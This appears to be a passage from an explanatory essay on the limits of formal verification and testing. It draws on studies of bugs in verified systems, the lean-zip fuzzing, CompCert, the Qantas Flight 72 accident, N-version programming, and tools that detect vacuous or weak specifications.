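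The trusted base of these systems includes the specification, the verification tools, and everything the program runs on, such as libraries, the operating system and the hardware. It also includes what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, which is unverified glue code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. The proof relies on a description of what this code does, and nobody has proved that the code matches it.

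"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, found by reading the code and specifications and by testing the running systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and simulated disk errors.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Glue code | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
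| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported that any program had passed verification if the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Implementation of the protocol | 0 | |

(One passage in the paper mentions four tool bugs, but only three fit the total.)

Most of the glue-code bugs came from wrong assumptions about the environment. Verdi's server relied on one network read returning a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. It also used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for line breaks inside a client's data, so a client could insert extra commands. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang.

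Another crash happened inside code that a tool had generated from proved code. When one copy of the data fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that lists the missing requests called itself too many times and ran out of memory. The function was mathematically correct, but the proof did not cover memory use. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems, and the researchers found no glue-code bugs in it.

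IronFleet had the worst tool bug. Its build tool read the prover's report only as far as the line that gives the number of errors. If the prover crashed, that number was zero and the crash message came further down, so the tool accepted every program, including one that asserted something false. IronFleet's distribution combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed whenever it started.

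The more interesting specification bug, also in IronFleet, was a missing requirement that the server recognise duplicate requests. If a client sends the request "add 1 to the counter" and the network delivers it twice, a server that doesn't recognise the duplicate adds 2. IronFleet's server did recognise duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to switch this feature off, the program still passed verification.

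IronFleet's developers confirmed this but did not regard it as a bug. They said they had known about it, that their definition of correctness didn't include it, and that the application could remove duplicates itself. This division of labour is reasonable if the application's programmer knows about it. The developers responded by adding a comment to the code stating what the specification leaves out. The other specification bug was a check in one of Chapar's example programs that could never fail, because it repeated a condition the program had just tested.

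The last row of the table is evidence in favour of verification. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study, looked specifically for protocol bugs and found none in the verified systems. In a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger, have many more users and had their bugs collected from bug reports. They also suggest a reason for the difference. A programmer's mistake is enough to break unverified code, but verified code violates a proved property only if a mistake in the specification or the tools also hides the programmer's mistake.

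The study found the bugs in a few hundred lines at the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it recommends testing that boundary heavily. It excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so its results can't show that those parts are sound.

Recent bugs in the proof checker Lean concern such a core, called the kernel. In August 2026, Brossard reported in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that the kernel could accept a proof that 0 = 1. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean apparently accepting a very short proof of the theorem, for which Anthropic had announced a Lean proof of 13 million lines. The bug behind the short proof affects all stable versions up to 4.33.1 and is fixed in version 4.34.0-rc1.

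Brossard's method requires a malicious program that runs inside Lean, so an author is unlikely to trigger the bug by accident. The bug matters when the proof comes from someone who might want to cheat, which is when a reader would most like to rely on the checker alone. A reader can guard against it by noting which version of the checker accepted the proof and rerunning the proof with a repaired version or an independently written checker.

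### What a compression theorem leaves out

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data, and proved theorems about it in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from the same year, describes an attempt to break the result, which has the name lean-zip. The post gives one of the main theorems, which in simplified notation is:

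```
size(data) < 1,073,741,824  →  decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

The theorem means that if we compress less than a gigabyte of data at any compression level and then decompress it, we get the original back.

| Step | Result for lean-zip |
|---|---|
| Exact theorem | Decompression undoes compression |
| Preconditions | The data is smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes |
| Environment | The computer has enough memory |
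| Trusted base | Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, the C compiler, the operating system and the hardware |
| Wanted properties not mentioned | Safe handling of files that lean-zip did not produce, limits on memory use, and whether the compressed data is any smaller |

The last entry matters because a pair of functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. Lean-zip has other theorems, including some about the compression format and its checksums, so this one is not a fair basis for judging the whole project. The entry about other people's files is more serious, because a program that opens ZIP files will eventually be given a malicious one.

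The blogger removed the theorems and documentation from the code so that the AI agent testing it wouldn't see it was verified and give up early. The agent, a version of Claude, then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. They made 105,823,818 attempts in about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib.

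The tests found two bugs. One was in lean-zip's archive parser, about which the developers had proved nothing. The parser reads a ZIP file's header to find out how much data follows. The header of a 156-byte file can specify several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and lean-zip tries to allocate that much memory and crashes. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the specified size with the size of the file. An attacker could use the lean-zip bug to shut down a service that accepts ZIP files (a denial of service).

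The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs run on, which is not itself written in Lean. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. On a 64-bit computer, n can be as large as 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, and adding 24 to that wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and tries to read an enormous amount of data into them, overwriting whatever is stored next to them. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this too. This is the same kind of overflow that broke binary search, but here it was in the trusted base and affected every version of Lean 4 up to the time of the test. A fix was pending when the post appeared.

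The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which the post rightly calls remarkable, but this is weaker evidence for the theorems than it seems. The agent attributed the result to Lean's type system, which rules out many memory errors in any ordinary Lean program, even one with no theorems proved about it. The unverified archive parser had no memory errors of its own either. Fuzzers that watch for crashes also wouldn't detect a program that returned the wrong data without crashing, which is the failure the theorem excludes.

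### A compiler that held up

A fairer test of what proofs add needs verified and unverified programs that do the same job. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compared eleven compilers, which translate programs written in a language such as C into instructions for a processor. The eleven included the widely used GCC and LLVM, and CompCert, an optimising compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's behaviour.

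"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the others, that compiler was probably wrong, so nobody needed to know the right answer in advance. This works only if every program has a single meaning, so Csmith avoids the 191 situations in which the C standard leaves a program's behaviour undefined. Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and also produced wrong code without any warning.

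CompCert had such errors too. The first involved the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the result should be 1, but CompCert's code returned 0. Treating both sides as unsigned numbers gives 0, because −1 becomes 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which reads the C program and was unverified.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction stores a number in a signed 16-bit field, so the number can't be below −32,768, but CompCert produced the instruction with −44,432. The description was a weak specification because it omitted this limit, and the proof was valid for the processor as described. The bug did no harm in practice because the assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the instruction.

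In the middle end, which rewrites a program to make it run faster, the researchers found bugs in every other compiler but none in CompCert, where this part is proved, despite spending about six years of processor time looking. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested for which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. CompCert's main developer had meanwhile extended the proof to some of the conversions between number types that had caused the front-end bugs.

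Csmith's programs did not use floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, among other features, so the result is not evidence of how CompCert handles those. But the same programs exposed errors in the middle ends of all the other compilers. Compilers also suit verification unusually well, because people want the translated program to do what the original does, and that requirement is already close to a mathematical statement. Ladkin's argument that some needs are themselves mathematical applies much better to compilers than to a Wi-Fi network.

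The gap between the compilers later narrowed, at least on tests of this kind. In a run of a million random programs, CompCert 2.0 made no detectable error and GCC compiled one program wrongly. In another million, CompCert 2.1, GCC and Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM, all made no detectable errors. By then, GCC and LLVM developers had fixed most of the hundreds of bugs reported to them from Csmith tests. CompCert's proof also covers programs that no random generator has produced, provided that its descriptions of C and the processor are right.

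## What testing against requirements can and cannot find

Csmith's developers could test eleven compilers without knowing the right answers in advance because they could compare the compilers with one another. Most testers have only one program and need some other way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Where the expected answer comes from

A test oracle is whatever testers use to decide whether a program's output is right. In a 1981 description quoted by DevelopSense, a blog on software testing, the computer scientist William Howden said an oracle can be a table, a hand calculation, a simulated result or an informal description of the requirements. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys ways to automate the oracle, and one of the main ways is to use a specification. Without automation, a person has to decide whether each output is right.

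When the specification is the oracle, any error in it passes into the expected output.

Suppose a shop wants to deliver orders of £50 or more for free, but the specification says "orders over £50". A good tester tries an order of exactly £50, because programmers often make mistakes at boundaries. The specification gives a delivery charge of £4 and the program charges £4, so the test passes, even though £50 is the one amount for which the program is wrong. A failed test, like a failed proof, could reveal the error. If a programmer had written what the shop wanted, the test would fail and somebody might ask the shop.

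Some oracles don't depend on the specification, so they don't inherit its errors. The fuzzers run on lean-zip needed no expected output, since nobody wants a program to crash. Tests written directly from the original need, and hidden from the program's author, can catch faulty code that a verifier has accepted against a wrong specification. These oracles can be wrong too. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, a post by a teacher of testing, describes oracles as useful tools that sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

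### What coverage counts

Companies often report structural coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests exercised, as a measure of how thorough their tests are. The simplest kind counts the instructions that ran. A stricter kind counts the decisions that came out both ways. The strictest in common use is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which the tests must show that each condition a decision depends on can change the outcome by itself. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires MC/DC for the most critical programs.

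Suppose the train-door controller opens the doors if the speed is 0 and a passenger has pressed the button. Three tests are enough:

| Test | Speed is 0 | Button pressed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Doors open |
| 2 | No | Yes | Doors stay shut |
| 3 | Yes | No | Doors stay shut |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the speed, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the button, so each condition has changed the outcome on its own. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but as few as 11 tests can satisfy MC/DC, so engineers find it practical.

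These three tests give the decision 100% coverage. But when the train stops in a tunnel and a passenger presses the button, the controller receives the same inputs as in test 1, which expects the doors to open. The missing condition is whether there is a platform outside. Coverage measures only the conditions in the code, so it can't reveal one that everybody left out.

Code coverage does help with a different kind of omission. If all the tests come from the requirements and some of the code never runs, a test may be missing, or a programmer may have added something sensible that nobody had written down. In the second case, the unexecuted code points to a gap in the requirements, but only because the programmer knew more than the document contained.

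### Who validates the requirements

In civil aviation, separate standards cover the software and the system as a whole. Under DO-178C, published in 2011, the software team receives requirements from the engineers responsible for the whole system and must show, by reviews, analyses and tests, that the software meets them. The team should report ambiguous or inconsistent requirements, but it isn't responsible for establishing that the requirements describe a safe aircraft.

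That job belongs to the system engineers, whose main guidance is ARP4754. The engineering society SAE issued it in 1996 and revised it as ARP4754A in 2010 and ARP4754B in 2023. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the guidance is that engineers should validate that the requirements are correct and complete, state their assumptions explicitly, pass them on to the people who need them and support them with data. The suggested methods include analysis, modelling, testing, experience with similar systems and engineering judgement. None of these is as certain as a proof, and several depend on how much the engineers know.

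A supplier who says that software was "developed to DO-178C" has made a claim about whether it does what the system engineers wanted. A buyer still needs to find out who validated the requirements, and how.

Carmakers' functional safety standard, ISO 26262, left a similar gap. It covers hazards that arise when electronic systems malfunction, for example because of a failed chip or a software bug. But a driver-assistance system can be dangerous without malfunctioning. A car that brakes for pedestrians, for instance, might come up behind a bus with a life-size advertisement of a person on the back and brake hard in fast traffic, even though its camera and program are working as designed.

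ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Its scope includes incomplete specifications, sensors and algorithms that aren't good enough for the conditions, and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Developers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, change the design to deal with those they know, and then search for unknown ones in simulation and on the road. They have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, because they can't list every situation a car will meet.

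### Qantas Flight 72

The ATSB's report concerns an accident on 7 October 2008, when an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. At 37,000 feet in clear weather, its nose suddenly dropped. The captain pulled back on his control stick at once, but for about two seconds it had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet before returning to its altitude. The dive threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth, on the Australian coast.

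The flight-control computers had caused both dives. They monitor the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers push the nose down. On this flight, they were responding to an incorrect value for this angle.

Three units supplied the computers with separate readings of the angle. For most other measurements the computers used the median of the three values, so one bad unit couldn't do much harm. Airbus had a good reason not to do this for the angle of attack. One sensor was on the left of the fuselage and the other two were close together on the right. When the aircraft slipped sideways, the two on the right could both be wrong in the same way, and the median would then follow them. So the computers averaged readings 1 and 2 and used reading 3 as a check:

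1. Compare all three readings with their median, 25 times a second.
2. If reading 1 or 2 is too far from the median, use the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a reading stays too far from the median for more than one second, ignore that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
4. After the 1.2 seconds, take the current average of the two readings in use, without checking it, and return to normal operation.

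Airbus deliberately left the reading in step 4 unchecked. It considered 1.2 seconds the longest the computers could safely rely on an old value during a manoeuvre, so the computers had to take a new reading before they could hold a value again.

About two minutes before the first dive, unit 1 began to send occasional wildly wrong values. Airbus later reconstructed the dive in simulation:

| Time from first spike | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Angle the computers used |
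|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Normal | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, remembered |
| Less than 1 s | Normal again | 2.3° | 2.3°, remembered |
| 1.2 s | Second spike, 50.6° | 2.3° | 26°, the unchecked average |
| About 1.6 s | Normal again | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

Neither spike lasted long enough for the computers to reject the unit. At 26°, two protective functions acted together, one moving the elevators by 4° and the other by 6°, and the nose went down. The median of the three readings would have been about 2.3°.

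The ATSB concluded that the commands were consistent with how Airbus had designed the system to operate. Airbus had written the functional requirements in a formal graphical notation and generated much of the software from them automatically, so a coding error was unlikely. One requirement was that the aircraft behave acceptably during a runaway, in which a single angle reading drifts steadily further from the true value. The algorithm met this requirement, which did not cover spikes.

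Judging by its service record, the aircraft even met the certification rules. Airbus had classed an uncontrollable dive of this kind as "hazardous", and European guidance allowed hazardous events a probability of up to 10<sup>−7</sup> per flight hour. By the end of 2009, the A330 and its sister model, the A340, had flown 28 million hours with this one event, a rate of about 3.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour. Airbus's own target was stricter, at less than 10<sup>−9</sup>. If the aircraft had met that target, the chance of even one such event in 28 million hours would have been under 3%.

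### Why nobody found the flaw

Airbus had taken its first version of the algorithm from the A320, an earlier aircraft. Reviews, simulations and ground tests revealed no problem with it. Then, on a test flight in December 1991, the two right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct reading from the left. This exposed an error in the design, and Airbus replaced the algorithm. The replacement added the 1.2-second memory, which introduced the flaw that caused the accident.

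Airbus tested the new version against the situation that had prompted the change and repeated earlier tests to check that nothing else had broken. Nobody had a reason to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Engineers knew that spikes happened, but in their experience a flight had few, if any. The manufacturer of the sensor units had analysed how its equipment could fail, but had not listed repeated spikes.

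The safety assessment came closer, since it included the danger of a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew". But the analysts found only one possible cause, wrong readings from two units at the same time, and calculated that this was sufficiently improbable. Airbus had concluded that no failure of a single unit could cause such a command. The ATSB found no evidence that anyone had formally stated this assumption in the assessment or the specification.

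The ATSB doubted that Airbus should have written a better requirement. If the specification had required the algorithm to withstand every failure of a single unit, the engineers would probably have run the same tests, because they already believed it could. A requirement about repeated spikes would have worked better, but realistically nobody would have written one before noticing the problem.

Full coverage would probably not have helped either. In the ATSB's simplified description of the algorithm, a short spike and a lasting error in each reading are enough to exercise essentially every step. The accident required a particular interval between two events, which coverage doesn't measure.

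Airbus had a simulation of the flight controls that could have revealed the flaw. Its engineers could feed in any sensor values and see how the aircraft responded. Anyone who had tried the timing that occurred in the accident would have seen a level aircraft dive, and would have known without consulting any document that this was wrong. The ATSB thought that a systematic examination of how the algorithm handled different inputs, especially when switching between modes, would probably have found the problem. Such an examination would be a huge task for a whole flight-control system, but is more reasonable for one small change to a safety-critical function.

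In September 2006, the same sensor unit on the same aircraft had behaved the same way for half an hour without affecting the flight path. The crew reported it, engineers tested the unit and found no further fault, and it stayed in service. After the accident, Airbus removed the 1.2-second memory. It also reviewed how the computers processed other measurements and found less serious weaknesses in some cases.

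### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

To guard against programming errors, each flight-control computer on the A330 had two channels that calculated the same commands and compared results, with software written by separate teams. But both teams worked from the same specification, so both channels accepted the spike. Their results differed only briefly, and only because they took their readings at slightly different moments. That difference caused control to pass to other computers, which ran the same algorithm, and the aircraft dived again.

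N-version programming means running several separately written programs and taking the majority answer. If the programs fail independently and each fails on one input in a thousand, any two of them should both fail on only one input in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports a test of that assumption by Knight and Nancy Leveson, who also pointed out that verification can only compare two formal models. They gave one specification to 27 students at two American universities, and each student wrote a program without discussing it with the others. The program had to examine simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

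Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more, using a "gold" program from an earlier experiment as the oracle. The gold program had already undergone several million tests. Each test produced 241 results, and a program failed the test if any of them was wrong.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson observed, at least two should have failed together on only about 130 tests. Chance would typically change that number by about 11, and the observed number was about 100 times that far above it.

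Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are mathematically equivalent here, but limited computer precision sometimes makes them give different answers in borderline cases. Other students, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. People working independently can find the same part of a problem difficult and get it wrong in similar ways.

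The experiment used student programmers, one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The narrower conclusion, that nobody may simply assume that versions fail independently, seems safe. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption at the very low failure rates that critical systems need. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program now that language models write them cheaply.

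Knight and Leveson's experiment is not evidence about wrong specifications, because its design could not have detected an error in the specification. If the specification had told every program to launch at passenger aircraft, the gold program would presumably have done so too, and every such launch in the million tests would have counted as correct. Knight and Leveson had also already removed ambiguities that an earlier team had run into, and in their opinion none of the common faults came from the specification.

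Several programmers working from the same specification can still help find ambiguous sentences, because they may read them differently and write programs that disagree. Knight and Leveson's students also sent in questions about the specification, and when a question revealed a general flaw, everyone received the answer. But if a sentence is clear and wrong, the programs will agree on the wrong behavior. To catch that error, separate people would also have to write their own specifications, starting from the need. Knight and Leveson mention one project that did this and compared the two specifications mathematically before any programming began. Even then, two writers who shared a false belief about sensor units could put it in both specifications.

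### Tests that look beyond the specification

Some tests do validate, because their oracle is the user, the world or a person's judgement.

In an acceptance test, the customer decides whether to take the finished system. If the shop's owner places a £50 order and sees a delivery charge, she will complain, whatever the specification contains. But companies often write acceptance tests from the requirements document and attach them to the contract, and those tests check the same thing as earlier ones. Knight and Leveson's 200 tests were of this type, and no one who would use a missile interception system took part. An acceptance test is most useful when people who will use the system try their own work on it, including awkward cases they never thought to mention.

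A field trial runs the system where it will be used, so the inputs don't depend on what the specification's writers imagined. During the A340's test flight, real air produced a combination of readings that the simulations had not, and the aircraft reacted in a plainly undesirable way. A trial of the train doors on a working line would probably find the tunnel problem within days, since trains often stop between stations.

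Testing is unlikely to reveal failures that occur only in rare conditions. A failure with a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour would be expected once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The combination that pitched the nose of Flight 72 down appeared only once in those 28 million flight hours, on a passenger flight that in effect served as the test.

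In exploratory testing, a tester works without a fixed script and chooses each test in light of the last result. A tester who sees that the computers ignore a spike for 1.2 seconds might test what happens if another arrives just as that period ends. Testers judge the results by their own sense of what the system ought to do, so they can object to behaviour that the specification permits. This also makes the results harder to repeat and easier to dispute. A developer may answer that the system is working as specified, and somebody then has to decide whether the specification should change. The method depends heavily on what the tester knows, so a company exploring the behaviour of train doors should include someone who has worked on trains.

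## Checking a formal specification by machine

A formal specification is mathematics, so a tool can examine it before anyone has written the program, whereas a tester needs a running system to explore. Checking for contradictions first makes sense because a specification that contradicts itself can pass several of the other checks.

### Can anything satisfy it?

A specification is consistent if, for every input it allows, at least one output satisfies it. The sorting contract that required strictly increasing output is inconsistent because no output satisfies it for the input 2, 2. A tool can search for such inputs. A person can also show that a specification is consistent by writing a program, however slow, and proving that it always finishes and meets the specification.

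Once a tool has found the input 2, 2, the author can add a precondition that forbids lists with repeats, or allow equal neighbours in the output. Both repairs remove the contradiction, and the tool has no basis for choosing between them.

A contradiction among the assumptions is more dangerous because it makes proofs succeed. *The Move Prover*, by the blockchain auditing company CertiK, describes a case the company encountered while verifying a program in the Move language. The program was meant to create a new coin and store the permission to mint more of it in the owner's account. The postcondition was that the owner has this permission after a successful run, and Move's verifier accepted the program.

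CertiK's engineers then changed the program so that it destroyed the permission instead of storing it. The verifier accepted that too. It even accepted the postcondition `false`, which no successful run can meet. The cause was a line in somebody else's specification:

1. The program first checks that its caller has the owner's address, 0x1234.
2. It then calls a library function, which checks that the caller's address is the same as the coin's.
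3. The library's specification stated that the coin's address is always 0x0. This was a stand-in, because the verifier could not yet express the real value.
4. Since 0x1234 is not 0x0, the verifier concluded that the program always stops with an error.
5. The postcondition covers only successful runs. There were none, so every postcondition held.

Move's verifier has two options that expose this problem when used together. One searches for assumptions that cannot all be true, and the other treats a function that always stops with an error as a contradiction. With only the first on, the verifier does not report the problem. CertiK now routinely uses both options but warns that they miss some inconsistencies.

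A consistency check also finds a false assumption only if the assumption contradicts something else. If the stand-in had been 0x1234, this program would have caused no contradiction, but the library's specification would still have been false for everyone else's coins.

### Passing for the wrong reason

A consistent specification can still be vacuous. Suppose the rule for a chip is that a grant eventually follows every request. A chip in which no component can send a request meets this rule.

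A vacuity check alters part of a specification and reruns the proof to see whether that part makes any difference. For example, if a chip meets the rule that a grant eventually follows every request, a tool can replace "a grant" with an event that never happens. The chip can meet the new rule only if there are no requests. If it does, the original rule held whether or not the chip ever issues a grant.

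In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They found that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the environment. The 20% figure summarizes their own experience with hardware, so it is weak evidence of how common vacuous passes are in software today.

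The word "always" seems too strong. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman write that users often value such findings but regard some as meaningless. For example, a rule for the train doors might require an alarm to sound if the doors are open while the train is moving. The rule passes vacuously if the doors never open while the train is moving, which is the desired behavior. The tool reports this in the same way as the chip without requests.

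These checks need a system to compare with the altered specification. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* addresses the harder case of a specification written before any system exists.

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of tools for testing specifications written in Dafny. The simplest checks whether a contract's postconditions mention the input and the output, and it needs neither a program nor a proof. It would flag the first sorting contract, which never mentions the input.

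This check helped find five specification errors in six published verified systems. Only one was found through the strongest warning, that no postcondition depended on the input. The other four were found through a milder warning, that the contract constrained only part of the output, and each took less than an hour to find. Two of the five errors were in Amazon's verified encryption library. Its contracts for encrypting and decrypting were so weak that a program could have returned a single zero byte for every input and still passed. The library's code appeared to be correct, but the proof would not have prevented a later change from breaking it.

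In January 2022, a vacuous clause put users' money at risk at Notional Finance, a blockchain lending service that requires borrowers to put up collateral. Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review* explains that, for some accounts, the service valued a user's spare collateral at twice its real value. The person who reported the flaw showed on a private copy of the blockchain that a user could drain all 26.2 million DAI, a currency designed to be worth a dollar a unit, from one of the markets.

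According to Notional Finance's *critical bug payout report*, three audit firms had received the affected code. The code had also undergone a formal check designed to detect this flaw, but the check itself was wrong. Goldweber and colleagues report that part of the specification was vacuous, so the proof passed on the faulty program.

Such a clause is easy to write by accident. Someone might want to require that no currency appears in both of an account's lists, but instead write that any currency in both lists must be in the first. (This example is invented and is not Notional's clause.) The resulting clause is true of every account under any program, so a vacuity check should find it easily.

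Some tools now run a vacuity check automatically. *KAPILOT* (Wang, Ling et al., 2026) uses language models to write specifications for Rust programs and checks for contradictory preconditions after each successful proof. It produced specifications that verified for 48 of 54 functions, but only 31 were at least as good as the ones people had written, even though all 48 had passed the vacuity check.

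### Breaking the program on purpose

CertiK found its contradiction by mutation, which means making a small change to a program and rerunning the proof. If the proof still passes, the specification allows the changed behaviour.

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, give an example that shows what mutation can measure. A Java method called `changeCase` takes one character. It swaps the case of a letter, so b becomes B and B becomes b, and returns anything else unchanged. A language model wrote this specification for it:

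```
requires c >= 'A' && c <= 'z';
ensures (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z') ==> (\result >= 'A' && \result <= 'Z');
```

The postcondition requires a small letter to become a capital letter but doesn't specify which one, so a program that turned every small letter into Q would pass. It requires nothing for capital letters. The precondition is too strict. It excludes "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly, because the character code of "+" is lower than that of A and the code of "~" is higher than that of z.

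The verifier accepts the method with this specification. To measure how much the specification captures, a tool created 33 altered versions of the method. The completeness score is the share of these versions that fail verification. In the table, the empty specification is the postcondition `true`, which every result meets. The counts of failed versions are calculated from the scores.

| Specification | Altered programs that failed, of 33 | Completeness score |
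|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 0.09 |
| Weak, as above | 12 | 0.36 |
| Weak, with the precondition removed | 13 | 0.39 |
| Exact, fixing the result for every character | 31 | 0.94 |

The scores rank the specifications sensibly, but the individual numbers are harder to interpret. The empty specification can't reject any result. Its three failures occurred because the verifier could not prove a routine range check in the altered code, and the extra failure after the precondition was removed has the same cause. Removing the precondition repaired one of the specification's two faults, but the score barely changed.

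The exact specification cannot score 1.0, because two of the altered programs behave exactly like the original and any specification that rejected them would reject the original too. Anyone who sees a score of 0.94 has to examine the altered programs that the specification accepted to find out whether it is still missing anything.

Goldweber and colleagues apply the same idea in reverse, by altering the specification and leaving the program alone:

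1. Make one small change to the specification, such as replacing "at most" with "less than".
2. Discard the changed version if it is no stricter than the original, because the program is bound to meet it.
3. Discard it if it is vacuous.
4. Rerun the whole proof. If the program meets the changed version, report it.

A cash machine's contract might require only that the new balance be at most the old one. The program subtracts the amount withdrawn, which is always positive, so it still passes if we change "at most" to "less than". Unlike the stricter contract, the original allows a withdrawal that leaves the balance unchanged. The bank would not want that, so the original is too weak. The stricter contract is also too weak, because it allows the machine to deduct the wrong amount, but comparing the two shows which line of the contract needs correcting.

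Across all the experiments, 61 altered specifications survived, and Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 of them to be false alarms because the weakness was intentional. The survivors led the researchers to errors in two of the six published systems. One was a verified file server whose contract was so loose that a server could have met it by answering every request to write a file with an error message. Its developers already knew about this weakness. Running the tool took minutes on this server and up to about three hours on larger systems, using a cluster of 21 computers for the larger ones. Confirming the file server's error took one to two hours because the researchers first had to understand the system.

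This method uses the program as a second description of what people want, so it can miss a mistake that the program and the specification share.

### Consequences that ought to follow

Another way to test a specification, without the program, is to derive something from it that ought to be true. For example, a correct sorting contract must imply that the output is as long as the input. The contract that only requires order doesn't imply this, but adding the clause about equal multisets makes it provable. Jackson and Zave's derivation for the zoo turnstile is a larger check of the same kind, in which the consequence is the requirement itself.

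A failed proof attempt is ambiguous, because the solver may have given up. Goldweber and colleagues suggest trying to prove the opposite for a particular case. If a tool can prove that a sorting contract accepts the output 42, 500 for the input 42, 1, 500, the contract is wrong. They wrote 70 such proofs for specifications in which they had planted errors, and found every error. Twenty-one of the proofs needed extra hints, averaging fewer than two lines each. But they knew which errors they had planted, so a case in which they didn't know about the error beforehand is better evidence.

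That case was QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a shared ledger even if some of them cheat. Its developers had proved that the ledger stays consistent. The proof relied on a domain assumption, a description of what cheaters can do. Cheaters should be able to do anything except break the cryptography, so a cheater who has received an honest computer's digital signature should be able to pass it on. Goldweber and colleagues couldn't prove this from the description but could prove the opposite, because the description let cheaters reuse signatures only from certain types of message.

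Correcting the description made the proof of the whole protocol fail and uncovered a second error, which let cheaters use honest computers' signatures without having received them. A third error left one function so loosely specified that even an honest computer could immediately send a block with a full set of signatures. The description restricted cheaters too much in one respect and too little in others, and together these errors had allowed the proof to pass. QBFT's developers confirmed all three.

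A person has to think of the consequences to check, and can get them wrong. For example, an engineer who wrongly expected coins and entries at a zoo turnstile to alternate might change a correct specification to match that expectation.

### Right and wrong answers

It is often easier to think of examples than of general consequences. A tool can run a specification on answers that people already know to be right or wrong and compare its verdicts with theirs. Misu and colleagues built their tool, Spec-Harness, on this idea. Here are some checks of this type on the weak `changeCase` specification:

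| Input | Output | Wanted verdict | Verdict of the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | B | Accept | Accepts |
| b | b | Reject | Rejects |
| b | Q | Reject | Accepts |
| B | 7 | Reject | Accepts |
| + | + | Accept | Rejects, because of the precondition |

Spec-Harness reports four scores. Two measure how often the precondition accepts valid inputs and how often it rejects inputs that make the method fail. The other two measure how often the postcondition accepts correct outputs and how often it rejects altered ones. Unlike a single completeness score, these show which clause to change and whether to tighten or loosen it.

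Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 specifications that older tools and language models had generated and a verifier had accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition. Only 35.6% held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.
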